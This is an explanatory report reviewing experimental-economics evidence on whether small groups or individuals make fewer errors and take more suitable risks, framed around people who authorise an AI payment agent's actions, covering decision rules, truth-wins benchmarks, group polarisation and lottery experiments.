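# Are groups safer stewards of powerful tools than individuals? Evidence from laboratory economics

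## What does it mean to compare a group with an individual?

Since the early 1960s, psychologists and later economists have compared the decisions of small groups with those of people acting alone. In a typical experiment, one participant faces a choice for money, while two or three others face the same choice together and must agree on one answer. The results bear on the old question of whether one person or several should hold authority over something powerful. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, point out that boards of directors decide on corporate strategy and that congresses declare war. The same question now arises for AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. Somebody has to decide what an agent may spend, send or delete. In this report, the steward is whoever holds that authority, whether a person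 or a group.

Whether a group is a safer steward depends on what "safer" means, and experimenters separately measure at least four things the word can mean. One is making fewer errors. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. A careless steward might misread the agent's report and approve the same payment twice.

Risk-taking is harder to score because taking less risk is not always better. In *Teams and Individuals in Standard Auction Formats*, Karmeliuk and Kocher (2021) gave each decision maker 100 points and let them invest any portion in an asset that returned either two and a half times the stake or nothing, with equal chances. Investing everything yields 125 points on average but leaves the decision maker with nothing half the time, while investing nothing gives up an average gain of 25 points. The better choice for a steward depends on who would bear the loss and whether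 they could recover from it, so groups and individuals should be compared on whether they take suitable risks rather than on caution alone.

Restraint toward outsiders is a separate quality. The company could gain a little by paying a small supplier three months late. The supplier is a third party, meaning someone outside the deciding group who is harmed by its decision. Compliance with rules is also separate, since the late payment may be legal, while a false entry in the accounts is not. A steward can do well on one of these and badly on another. Good arithmetic helps a steward catch the double payment, but it helps just as much in working out how long to delay paying the supplier.

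### How the experiments work

Experimental economists pay participants according to their choices. Croson (2005), in *The Method of Experimental Economics*, contrasts this with the flat fee or course credit that is more common in psychology. She explains that economic theory predicts what people will do when money is at stake, not what they say they would do. People can be generous with imaginary money without giving anything up. Payment does not always change the average choice, but Croson cites a survey of 31 studies in which rewards almost always reduced the spread of choices around the predicted outcome. When participants play many rounds, researchers often pay for only one, drawn at random. Participants know this in advance, which keeps them from taking more risks as their winnings grow.

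Instructions in these experiments are usually worded neutrally. Participants choose "option A" instead of "going to court", because a loaded phrase might push everyone toward the answer that looks good. Croson grants that this makes the laboratory less like real life. The problem is probably most serious in experiments about rule-breaking, because the disapproval carried by a word like "fraud" helps restrain people outside the laboratory.

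Experimenters randomly assign people to work alone or in a group, so that clever or daring people do not end up mostly on one side. They then try to hold everything else equal. In their main experiment, Karmeliuk and Kocher had 252 participants, mostly undergraduates in Munich, bid in auctions either alone or in anonymous teams of three. Each team member first proposed a bid. If the proposals differed, the team had a limited time to agree in an online chat, and a team that failed to agree earned nothing from that auction. Every member received the full profit on the team's bid, so a point was worth as much to a team member as to a lone bidder. All three members saw the same private valuation of the good, so a team had no more information than an individual. Lone bidders had to write a short explanation of each bid, with a chance to revise it, because otherwise teams would have thought more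 than individuals just because they had to talk.

Group experiments need many participants to produce few independent observations, so a study's headcount can make its findings look firmer than they are. A group of three makes only one decision, and researchers cannot count decision makers who meet in the same market as separate cases because they influence one another. When Karmeliuk and Kocher compared profits in one of their auction formats, 126 participants supplied 11 independent observations.

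The teams in Munich were unitary groups, meaning that each had to reach one joint decision and its members gained or lost together. Bornstein's *A Classification of Games by Player Type* distinguishes such groups from individuals and from non-cooperative groups, whose members act independently and cannot bind themselves to a common plan. Three directors who share one bonus and sign one instruction to the payment agent form a unitary group, but three department heads who each have a login and a budget to defend do not. Most experiments that compare groups with individuals use unitary groups, partly because they are the simplest case, but real committees often fall between the two types.

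How group members communicate also matters, and some researchers seat them around a table while others connect them by anonymous chat. In the gift-exchange game, an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to give in return. Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list of experiments, describe a study of this game in which groups that used chat offered lower wages than individuals did. When groups met face to face, the wages they offered did not differ significantly from those individuals offered, and groups in the worker's role gave more effort. A claim that groups are more selfish therefore needs to specify the kind of group and how its members communicated.

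Researchers also have to choose whom to compare. In a between-subject design, some people decide alone and different people decide in groups. In a within-subject design, the same people do both, one after the other. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, reports that 41 of 58 studies in one survey of experimental economics used a between-subject design. A within-subject design gives more precise estimates from the same number of people and shows how each person changes, but it assumes that everyone stays to the end, that choices do not drift with time, and that the effect of one condition does not spill over into the next. Spillover is a concern with groups because a person who has just heard two colleagues argue for a choice may keep making it alone.

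### What the votes would do on their own

A group can choose differently from an individual even when each member behaves as they would alone, because the group's choice also depends on its decision rule, the procedure that turns members' choices into the group's choice. Most of the confusion in comparing groups with individuals comes from overlooking this rule.

Suppose a payment agent asks permission to exceed a legal spending limit, and any one person deciding alone would approve with probability 0.6. Three such people then vote independently, without talking to each other. Under majority rule, the group approves if all three vote to, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, for a total of 0.648. If approval must be unanimous, the probability is 0.216. If any one member can approve the request, the group refuses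 only when all three refuse, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so it approves with probability 0.936.

| Who must choose to break the limit | Probability that the group breaks it | Probability that a given member is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three | 0.648 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.216 | 0.36 |
| Any one of three | 0.936 | 0.16 |

These figures are the aggregation benchmark, which is how often a group would break the limit if its members voted exactly as they choose alone. The same people would break it about a fifth of the time or nearly always, depending on the voting procedure. Majority rule changes the rate least, moving it further toward whichever choice is already more common. If each person broke the limit with probability 0.4, majority rule would lower the group's rate to 0.352.

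The benchmark separates two questions that are easy to run together. Imagine that groups in which all three must agree break the limit 40% of the time. Compared with the 60% for a person alone, the arrangement has made things safer. Compared with the benchmark of 21.6%, the members have become much readier to break the limit than they were by themselves, and the decision rule is hiding it. Someone choosing a procedure for a company may care mainly about the first comparison. Only a departure from the benchmark shows that being in a group changed how people behaved, and that is what one needs to know before predicting what the same people would do under another rule. (The figures also assume independent choices. If three colleagues always think alike, every rule gives 0.6.)

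The last column of the table concerns pivotal members, those whose choice changes the group's outcome given what the others choose. Under majority rule, a member is pivotal when the other two split. When any one member can act, a member is pivotal only if both of the others hold back, which happens 16% of the time here. Someone who weighs outcomes strictly by their probability should vote as they would choose alone, because their vote matters only when it decides the result. Not everyone weighs risks this way, and Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, note a theoretical argument that people who don't can choose differently in a vote merely because they may not be pivotal.

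Their own experiment shows how the benchmark can change a well-known result. Groups of five met in a private room to decide how generously to repay a gift, after each member had privately recorded what they would choose for the whole group. On average, the groups repaid less than the individuals had wanted to. Ambrus and colleagues traced this mainly to the spread of opinions rather than to a selfish influence in the discussion. A few very generous people had pulled the average up, while the groups settled close to the median, or middle, member's choice. If five people would repay 0, 1, 2, 6 and 11 points, their average is 4 and their median is 2, so a group that settles on 2 looks stingy even though nobody has changed their mind. An earlier version of the work, *Group versus individual decision-making* (Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak, 2009), reported no shift from the median choice in this game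 when groups voted publicly without discussion. The groups' choices also varied less than the individuals' did, since groups tended to curb their extreme members. That may be useful in itself for a steward, if extreme choices are the concern.

Groups' decisions sometimes differ from the benchmark. Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Are More Libertarian than Individuals*, asked participants whether to remove options from another person's menu. One menu offered money today or more money in six months, and the other offered money for that person or a donation to a climate charity. Everybody first decided alone. Then 111 people decided alone again, while 192 formed pairs that chatted and had to agree. A split pair has no majority, so the researchers assumed that such pairs would remove options half the time. On that assumption, pairs should have removed options in 31% of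 cases on the first menu and 51% on the second, but they did so in 11% and 41%.

The second of those gaps is only marginally significant. It also looks twice as large when pairs are compared with people who decided alone in the second round, 62% of whom intervened on the charity menu. Part of the discrepancy may arise because people's choices drift between rounds even without a group. Among those working alone, people who had left a menu untouched in the first round removed something from it in the second in 27% of cases. A benchmark built from first-round choices misses such changes, so it is useful to run both comparisons, as Doerrenberg and colleagues did. The clearest sign that pairing itself mattered is that pairs whose members had disagreed beforehand intervened in 26% of cases, well below half.

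### From psychology to economics

The field began with James Stoner's unpublished 1961 MIT thesis on whether groups recommend riskier choices than individuals do. Psychologists took up the question, and some went on to study rivalry between groups. Kugler and colleagues attribute economists' late arrival to standard game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do. It assumes that people know their own interests, calculate without mistakes, care only about their own payoff and expect the same of everyone else. Under these assumptions, a unitary group and an individual would both find the best answer to a problem that has only one, so comparing them would show no difference. Economists became more interested in the late 1990s, after experiments had shown how often individuals violate them.

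The benchmark is still the game-theoretic prediction, which is the choice of a player who cares only about their own money, reasons without error and expects the same of others. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) describes the trust game, in which one player passes some money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player passes back as much or as little as they like. The prediction is that no money moves, because a selfish second player would return nothing and a first player who foresees this would send nothing. Yet if the first player sends $10 and the second returns half of the resulting $30, both finish with $15. According to Kugler and colleagues, individuals in experiments send about half of what they have and get back roughly 95% of the amount they sent.

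Two reviews summarised the evidence in 2012. Kugler and colleagues concluded that, in most experiments, groups come closer than individuals to the rational and selfish behaviour that game theory predicts. They noted exceptions, including highly competitive settings such as some auctions, where groups have sometimes done worse. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, concluded that groups are more likely to follow the game-theoretic prediction, while biases, cognitive limits and social considerations sway individuals more.

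That last list mixes things a steward should lose, such as biases, with things a steward may need, such as social considerations. Losing a bias reduces errors, but a group that sets aside social considerations may give less thought to the supplier who waits three months for payment. A group that moves toward the prediction could be doing either or both, and the distance it has moved does not show which. Neither conclusion would establish whether the group is honest or obeys rules, although *Team Decision Making*, a later review by Kocher, Praxmarer and Sutter (2024), covers research on moral dilemmas.

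## Do groups reason better than individuals?

Groups have a clear advantage on demonstrable tasks, where one member can find the right answer and then prove it to the others. Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, give the example of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A beginner may struggle with it, but anyone who has solved it can explain the solution in a few sentences. In a judgement task, such as choosing between two good job applicants, nobody can prove an answer right. A steward faces both kinds of task. Bank records can show whether a payment agent has paid an invoice twice, but whether a new supplier deserves its higher price is mostly a matter of judgement.

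If a member who sees the answer can always convince the rest, a group should solve a problem whenever at least one of its members would solve it alone. Psychologists call this standard "truth wins". When each person alone solves the problem with probability p, a group of r people should solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. The same formula applies to the rule that lets any one member break a spending limit, except that here one member is enough for the group to reach the right answer.

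In 1932 Marjorie Shaw had groups of four work on puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, and the groups solved more of them than individuals did. In the 1950s Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon reanalysed Shaw's data and proposed a stricter standard, truth-wins, under which a group should solve any problem that at least one of its members could solve alone. According to the review that Cooper and Kagel cite, freely interacting groups very rarely exceed this standard and usually fall below it. A group can therefore outperform a typical individual and still fail to use some of what its members know.

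### Probability errors and group size

*On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) tested groups on a well-known error. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and said which was more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the original study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of participants chose the second option.

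Charness and colleagues asked 361 students in California the question. Some answered alone, while others discussed it in pairs or trios and then each gave their own answer. Some could earn $4 for a correct answer, and the rest received a flat fee. The table compares their error rates with those the truth-wins formula predicts from the answers of students who worked alone.

| | Alone | Pairs | Pairs, if truth wins | Trios | Trios, if truth wins |
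|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for a correct answer | 58.1% | 48.2% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| $4 for a correct answer | 33.0% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% |

Larger groups made fewer errors, though the drop was never as large as the formula predicts. Paying people who worked alone reduced errors almost as much as letting unpaid people talk in groups of three. The statistical tests count every participant separately, although the 48 people in paid trios had just discussed their answers in 16 groups, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Some apparent errors may also come from the wording, since a participant could take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

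In an earlier paper, *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk* (2007), the same economists, Charness, Karni and Levin, set a problem with no such ambiguity. Participants faced two sets of six face-down cards, which were in one of two equally likely states. In the good state, the left set held four black cards and two white ones, and the right set was all black. In the bad state, the left set held two black and four white, and the right set was all white. Each player drew a card from the left set, looked at it and put it back, then chose which set to draw from next.

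If black cards pay and the first card, drawn from the left, is black, the probability of the good state is two thirds. Drawing from the left again wins with probability (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, while drawing from the right wins with probability 6/9, so the player should switch to the right. After a white card, the player should stay with the left, which wins with probability 4/9, compared with 3/9 for the right. Both choices go against the instinct to stay with a side that has just won and leave one that has just lost. Pairs made fewer mistakes than individuals, and trios made fewer still.

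### Learning how others will play

In other problems, the best choice depends on what other people do. In the guessing game, or "beauty contest", every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, often two thirds. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. If everyone reasons that far, the average will be 33 and the best choice is 22. Another step gives 15, and repeating the reasoning leads eventually to zero, the game-theoretic prediction. Zero is a poor choice against ordinary opponents, however, because if they average 33, the winning number is around 22.

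In *The Decision Maker Matters* (2005), Kocher and Sutter compared individuals with small groups in this game and concluded that groups are not smarter "per se" but learn faster. Kugler and colleagues report that individuals and groups guessed similarly in the first round, but groups chose lower numbers in the next three. Groups also earned more when they competed directly against individuals, which is better evidence of skill than choosing a low number. The result does not seem to depend on cleverer people joining groups. In *Individual or team decision-making* (2006), about 60% of participants chose to decide in a team. Kugler and colleagues note that less able participants were more likely to choose a team, yet the teams still learned faster.

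Groups had no advantage over individuals in the first round. This matters for a steward because a committee that approves a single irreversible transfer can't learn from earlier mistakes, as it could if it were reviewing hundreds of similar payments.

Cooper and Kagel studied learning in a more complicated game, where a monopolist tries to keep a competitor out of its market. The monopolist has high or low costs, with equal probability, and chooses one of seven output levels. The competitor sees the output but not the costs, and gains by entering only if the costs are high. A monopolist who ignores the competitor will choose output 2 if its costs are high and 4 if they are low. In the first version of the game, a competitor who cannot tell the two types apart should stay out, so a high-cost monopolist does better to choose 4 as well. In the second version, a competitor who cannot tell them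 apart should enter, so a low-cost monopolist has to raise output to 6, which a high-cost one cannot profitably copy.

Individuals and two-person teams, whose members communicated by instant message, both started by ignoring the competitor. Teams learned slightly faster in the first version but fell short of the truth-wins standard. They did much better in the second, harder version. In one block of games with experienced players, low-cost monopolists run by teams played strategically 88% of the time, against a truth-wins figure of 71%. Part of that lead arose because competitors in the team sessions gave monopolists a stronger incentive to play strategically. After adjusting for this, Cooper and Kagel put the teams at 63%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the standard.

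The difference was largest when players who had learned the first version switched to the second. Individuals with this experience did slightly worse than beginners, while experienced teams did better than beginner teams. For the first two blocks after the switch, experienced teams also beat the truth-wins standard, even after the adjustment for incentives. They may have done better because, judging by their messages after the switch, they were much more likely than beginner teams to reason from the competitor's point of view.

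Even so, Cooper and Kagel (2009) found in *Equilibrium selection in signaling games with teams* that teams' play violated one of the simplest principles in game theory, which is to rule out any move that would leave a player worse off than some alternative whatever the other side did. Like the first-round guesses, this suggests that teams learn quickly from experience more than they deduce the answer in advance. Conversation seems to be part of how they learn. In *A failure to communicate*, players received advice from others but could not talk back. Those with strategic advisers played better but fell well short of the truth-wins standard. A manager who reads two memos and decides alone may therefore lose some of the benefit of a discussion.

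Alan Blinder and John Morgan used a task closer to a real committee's work. Students who had taken a macroeconomics course set the interest rate in a simulated economy. Demand shifted at an unannounced moment, random noise obscured the shift, and players scored points for keeping unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. Twenty sets of five students played both alone and together. Groups averaged 88.3 points out of 100, and individuals averaged 85.3. Groups' first change to the interest rate was in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

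Charness and Sutter report that groups decided as quickly as individuals, both in this experiment and in a second one about guessing the contents of an urn, although Blinder and Morgan had expected groups to be slower. Speed here means how much information a decision maker collected before acting. In the simulated economy, groups waited an average of 2.3 quarters after the shift and individuals 2.45, a difference that could easily be chance. Blinder and Morgan did not time the discussions, though they were quite certain that groups took longer by the clock. Clock time is the relevant measure for a steward who has to stop a faulty payment agent within a minute.

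### Best member or average member?

When the right answer to a task can be demonstrated, a group that talks can do about as well as its best member. Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014), in *Effort and Performance*, asked participants to choose between options that each covered certain bead colours and paid $20 if a randomly drawn bead was one of them. With 8 lime, 36 pink, 45 white and 11 green beads, an option covering pink and green has a 47% chance of winning, and one covering white and lime has a 53% chance. The harder tasks had up to 12 colours and 12 options. Trios who discussed the problem face to face chose the best option in 87% of tasks, compared with 72% for individuals.

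Besedeš and colleagues estimate that these trios matched how their best member would have done alone. Discussion apparently helped them find and follow their strongest solver but did not produce better methods than that person already had. Some knowledge still goes unused, because the best solver is sometimes wrong when a colleague is right. If people's errors were independent, at least one of three would find the best option in 98% of tasks.

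People did worse when they shared the outcome without talking. In other trios, members worked separately, and one member's answer, drawn at random, determined everyone's pay. They chose the best option in 67% of all tasks. In the most complex tasks they did so 47% of the time, compared with 65% for individuals. Besedeš and colleagues attribute the gap to reduced effort, since each person's work had only a one-in-three chance of counting. Three managers who each look over an agent's requests separately may check them less well than one manager who is solely responsible.

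Discussion adds little when no answer can be shown to be correct. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, gave 156 students some tasks with a demonstrably correct answer and some without. All the students decided alone at the start and end, and most decided in trios in between. One task with a correct answer offered two lotteries on the roll of a 20-sided die. The first paid €35 on four numbers, €30 on one and €5 on three. The second paid €35 on five numbers, €10 on two and €5 on one. The second is better, since it raises the €30 prize to €35 and two of the €5 prizes to €10, but the first looks tempting because two of its three prizes are large. Discussion helped trios avoid choosing the worse lottery in tasks like this, and their members later chose better alone.

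In one of the judgement tasks, students chose between a safer lottery and a riskier one, then chose again after the chances of winning had been cut to a quarter. Expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, requires the same choice both times but allows either one. Discussion had almost no effect on consistency, while counting votes made groups less consistent than individuals. Baillon and colleagues show how voting can have this effect. Suppose 30% of people choose the safer lottery twice, 30% choose the riskier one twice, and 40% switch from safer to riskier. Most people are consistent, but 70% choose the safer lottery the first time and 70% choose the riskier one the second time. Groups of three voting by majority would therefore switch 57% of the time.

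### Where groups do worse

The experiments above gave all members of a group the same information, so they did not test how well groups pool what different members know. Committees are formed partly to do this, and failing to do it is one of their main weaknesses. Kugler and colleagues report that groups dwell on facts most members already know and neglect those that only one or two hold. Part of the reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each of three members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.4, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 0.784, and a fact known to one with probability 0.4. So three managers may spend a meeting on a supplier's low prices while the one who has heard that the supplier is near bankruptcy never mentions it. People also treat shared facts as more important and rate colleagues who repeat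 them as more competent.

Groups can also be slower to abandon a failing project. Glen Whyte described situations in which a decision maker had already put considerable money into a failing course of action, and spending more might rescue it but would more likely make matters worse. Groups were more likely than individuals to make the mistake of continuing. A plausible reason is that a member who wants to stop cannot prove that the project won't recover.

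Jerel Slaughter and colleagues found another weakness when they asked people to choose among hypothetical job candidates. Suppose one candidate has more experience and another has better test scores. Adding a third who resembles the first but is slightly worse tends to draw people toward the first, though it should not affect the choice between the original two. This decoy effect was stronger in groups than in individuals, perhaps because the first candidate's superiority to the decoy is an easy argument to make in a meeting. Kugler and colleagues describe a similar pattern among stock-picking clubs, which favour shares with a good story behind them more than individual investors do, even though the stories do not improve returns.

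Discussion reduces some biases. In one experiment that Kugler and colleagues cite, it cut a measure of overconfidence by 24%. But groups tend to adopt answers that members can argue for persuasively, and those answers are not always correct. Besedeš and colleagues mention an experiment in which groups often settled on intuitive but wrong answers to probability problems.

The evidence from auctions is divided. In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only a rough estimate of its value. The winner is often the person who overestimated it most, so people who bid close to their estimates tend to lose money when they win, a problem economists call the winner's curse. James Cox and Stephen Hayne compared individuals with groups of five. According to Charness and Sutter's summary, they found no significant difference in overbidding overall. Among winning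 bidders, groups overbid significantly more in one of four treatments. Kugler and colleagues add that this happened only when the bidders were experienced and the members of a group shared the same information.

Marco Casari, Jingjing Zhang and Christine Jackson found the opposite in a company takeover experiment, where groups placed better bids and suffered much less from the winner's curse. To see how the curse arises in a takeover, suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to a buyer. A bid of 60 loses money on average, even though the average firm is worth 75 to the buyer, because an owner who knows the firm's value accepts only if it is worth less than 60. Firms sold at this price are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15 on average.

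Rivalry may explain part of the conflict, since bidders in an auction compete with each other, while the buyer in this takeover faces only a seller. But it cannot explain all of it, because Charness and Sutter also describe a competitive asset market in which prices stayed closer to true values when pairs traded than when individuals did. Cooper and Kagel observe that almost everyone falls for the winner's curse, even though the strategy for avoiding it is demonstrable. If only 5% of people work out that strategy, a group of five has a 23% chance of including at least one of them. That could explain why groups do no better than individuals in auctions. It would not explain why groups did worse, but there is little evidence that they do.

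### Better reasoning and the group's goal

A group that pursues its goal more competently is safer only if the goal is acceptable. In the first version of Cooper and Kagel's market game, teams learned sooner how to bluff, with high-cost monopolists keeping a competitor out by posing as low-cost ones. In the second version, thinking from the competitor's side helped low-cost monopolists show truthfully that their costs were low. Players used the same skill to deceive or to be honest, depending on which earned them more.

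## Do groups take greater risks than individuals?

Until 1961, most social psychologists expected groups to be cautious. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, gives the common-sense reason that people in a discussion should restrain each other's rash ideas. Stoner found the opposite when he gave participants hypothetical dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups that had to agree on a recommendation. Kugler and colleagues describe one dilemma in which a person could work on a single hard problem, with high rewards for success and almost nothing for failure, or on several easy problems with small rewards. Groups were more likely than individuals to recommend the risky option, and psychologists named this the risky shift.

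In 1962 Frode Nordhøy found evidence of exceptions, in which groups were more cautious than their members, and Stoner himself later found more. Eliaz, Ray and Razin (2006), in *Choice Shifts in Groups*, recount how researchers then adopted the broader term "choice shift" for a systematic difference, in either direction, between a group's decision and the average of its members' earlier individual decisions.

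To see how both kinds of shift can occur, suppose five colleagues are considering two dilemmas. One is whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a start-up, and the other is whether a couple should put their savings into one company's shares. Each colleague writes down the lowest chance of success, out of ten, at which they would recommend the risk, so a lower number means they are more willing to take it. Then they discuss each dilemma and agree on an answer.

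| | Join the start-up | Buy the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 |
| Carla | 4 | 7 |
| David | 4 | 8 |
| Eva | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 7 |
| Group's answer | 3 | 8 |

Before talking, the colleagues leaned toward risk on the job and toward caution on the shares, and discussion pushed them further in each direction. Psychologists call this tendency group polarisation. CFA UK's *Group polarisation and risky decisions* explains that a cautious shift may occur when the members' average position starts nearer the cautious end of the scale.

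The medians in this example are also 4 and 7, so these shifts do not come from groups settling on their middle member's answer, as groups repaying a gift tended to do. Experiments with mock juries, by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and others, allow for that effect by comparing verdicts with the median, and they show that polarisation is more than an effect of averaging. Eliaz and colleagues report that juries chose harsher punishments than their median member when most jurors had favoured strong punishment, and milder ones when most had favoured little.

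Stoner's dilemmas are weaker evidence about risk itself. Jagau and Offerman (2018) point out in *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts* that such questions do not translate clearly into the gambles decision theorists study. Someone who would accept a 30% chance of success at the start-up may be bold, or may just imagine that the job pays very well.

### Why would a group shift?

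One explanation is that members hear persuasive arguments they had not thought of. If most of the colleagues favour the start-up, most of the arguments they bring will favour it too. Carla, who had thought of two advantages, may hear three more. Groups also tend to repeat what most members already know, which can make the discussion still more one-sided.

Social comparison is another possible explanation. People want to look good to the rest of the group, so if boldness seems admirable in a career choice, they don't want to be less bold than their colleagues. When they learn where the others stand, they move a little further in the approved direction. A related explanation, based on group identity, is that people who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the views that seem to set it apart.

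These explanations lead to different predictions. If new arguments cause the shift, it should disappear when members see each other's answers without hearing any reasons. If social comparison causes it, seeing the answers should be enough. If identity matters most, the same answers should influence people more when they come from fellow members than from strangers.

In *Risky Investment Decisions*, Viscusi, Phillips and Kroll told participants all the probabilities and payoffs, and found that merely seeing what others in the group chose changed people's behaviour significantly. Jagau and Offerman cite a series of studies, going back to the 1970s, in which choices shifted without discussion. New arguments therefore cannot fully explain the shifts. People may also want to look good, or they may be unsure which gamble suits them and take their colleagues' choices as advice.

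Friedkin argues in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* that shifts arise from unequal influence among members. In the start-up example, the group would reach 3 if Ana and Ben dominated the conversation, whatever their reasons. Testing this would require measuring who influences whom, since the same starting opinions could produce a shift in either direction.

### Voting when one's vote may not count

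An early explanation of the risky shift was that members feel less responsible for a bad outcome when they share the decision. This alone could not explain cautious shifts. Eliaz and colleagues turned the idea into a theory that predicts both risky and cautious shifts without relying on discussion or social pressure.

Their theory starts from the Allais paradox, a common inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain 100 million francs to a gamble with an 89% chance of 100 million, a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Expected utility theory rules out holding both preferences, because the second choice is the same as the first with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from each option. People seem to give extra weight to a small chance of getting nothing when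 they could have had a sure gain.

Voting in a group also changes how certain a member is to get each option. A member who votes for the safe option gets it only if that vote is pivotal or the group would choose it anyway. Eliaz and colleagues use *a* for the probability that the member is pivotal and *b* for the probability that the group takes the safe option when the member is not.

In an example from Jagau and Offerman, a group member can vote for a certain €5 or for a gamble with a 50% chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. The member is pessimistic and squares the probability of reaching each level of winnings. The gamble is then worth 20 × 0.5² = €5, so the member would be indifferent if deciding alone. In the group, the member's vote decides the outcome with probability 0.4.

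If the group otherwise plays safe, a vote for the safe option guarantees €5. A vote for the gamble gives an 80% chance of at least €5, including a 20% chance of €20. It is worth 5 × 0.8² for the first €5 plus 15 × 0.2² for the other €15, or 3.8, so the member votes for safety. If the group otherwise gambles, a vote for the gamble is worth 5. A vote for safety gives a 70% chance of at least €5, including a 30% chance of €20, and is worth 5 × 0.7² + 15 × 0.3² = 3.8. The member now votes for the gamble, although their taste for risk has not changed.

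Eliaz and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of preferences, anyone who shows the Allais paradox will shift in this way. For every value of *a*, such a person shifts toward risk when *b* is below a threshold and toward caution when it is above. The theory implies that what happens when members disagree affects how they vote. Managers would become more cautious if a payment agent could make a risky transfer only with everyone's approval, and bolder if the transfer went ahead unless everyone objected.

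Jagau and Offerman tested the theory of Eliaz and colleagues against a simpler explanation, conformity to the majority. They put 280 participants in Amsterdam into groups of five, which chatted briefly before seeing any gambles. Each person then chose alone in six problems, such as €8 for certain or a 60% chance of €16, and later faced the same options again under new conditions. In one condition, the computer imposed a default option with probability 0.6 and otherwise followed the participant's choice. These participants knew nothing about the others' preferences, so only the theory predicted a pattern in their choices. They switched toward the default in 26.6% of the cases where they could and away from it in 24.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only switches toward risk were significantly more common when the default was risky.

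Learning what the majority wanted had a much larger effect. When there was no default and each choice affected only the participant's own pay, people in the minority switched in 42.1% of cases, compared with 14.4% for people in the majority. When any member's choice could determine the whole group's pay, the figures were 52.9% and 14.5%. Some switching is probably inconsistency, which may be why even people in the majority did it. An unpublished experiment by Gurdal and Miller, which Jagau and Offerman describe, also contradicts the theory. The group gambled unless every member voted against it. According to the theory, this rule should have made members bolder, but they voted more cautiously than they chose alone.

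When a group chooses between two options, conformity alone can produce polarisation. If three of five people prefer a gamble and the other two give in, support rises from 60% to 100%. When people choose a position on a scale, conformity should draw them toward the middle, so it can't explain why a mock jury ends up with a more extreme position than its median member. Persuasive arguments may explain that, but participants in Amsterdam could not discuss the gambles, so their results are not evidence for or against this explanation. The clearest lesson for stewards is that managers who see their colleagues' votes on a risky transfer before casting their own will probably give less independent opinions.

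### Lotteries with real money

Economists began to replace Stoner's dilemmas with lotteries that paid cash. Five experiments, each of which paid out one randomly drawn lottery, compared people deciding alone with groups of three, and their results conflict.

Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk preference differentials of small groups and individuals*, asked how much individuals and groups would pay for lottery tickets. An earlier version of the paper compares 52 individuals with 16 groups, using prizes of $20 per player and chances of winning from 10% to 90%. A ticket with a 10% chance is worth $2 on average, so someone who would pay only $1 for it is averse to risk. Groups valued the riskiest tickets less than individuals did, but they valued the safest ones somewhat more, at roughly their average return. Groups also differed less from one another than individuals did in seven of the nine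 lotteries.

*Comparing Small‐Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery‐Choice Experiments* (Baker, Laury and Williams, 2008), which reviewers often cite as evidence that groups are more cautious, reports mixed results. On average, groups did not differ significantly from separate people who decided alone. In a second comparison, the same people decided alone, then together, then alone again, and groups chose more low-risk lotteries than their members had on average. This could happen without anyone changing their mind if groups followed their median member and the median differed from the average, but the members' later solo choices also moved toward the group's.

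*Group and individual risk preferences* (Masclet, Colombier and colleagues, 2009) found that groups picked the safe option more often than individuals did, particularly when the chance of winning was low. The study recruited self-employed and salaried workers. Group members could not talk to each other and had up to five rounds of voting to reach unanimity. If they still disagreed, the computer chose at random. Members who were more willing to take risks were more likely to change their votes.

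Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2013), in *Preferences over Social Risk*, found no difference in risk aversion between individuals and groups when members knew nothing about each other's attitudes to risk. They had 108 students choose alone and in 36 groups, which decided by majority vote without discussion. Morone and Temerario (2015), in *Eliciting Preferences Over Risk*, give the averages as 0.57 for individuals and 0.59 for groups, on a common scale of risk aversion where zero means indifference to risk.

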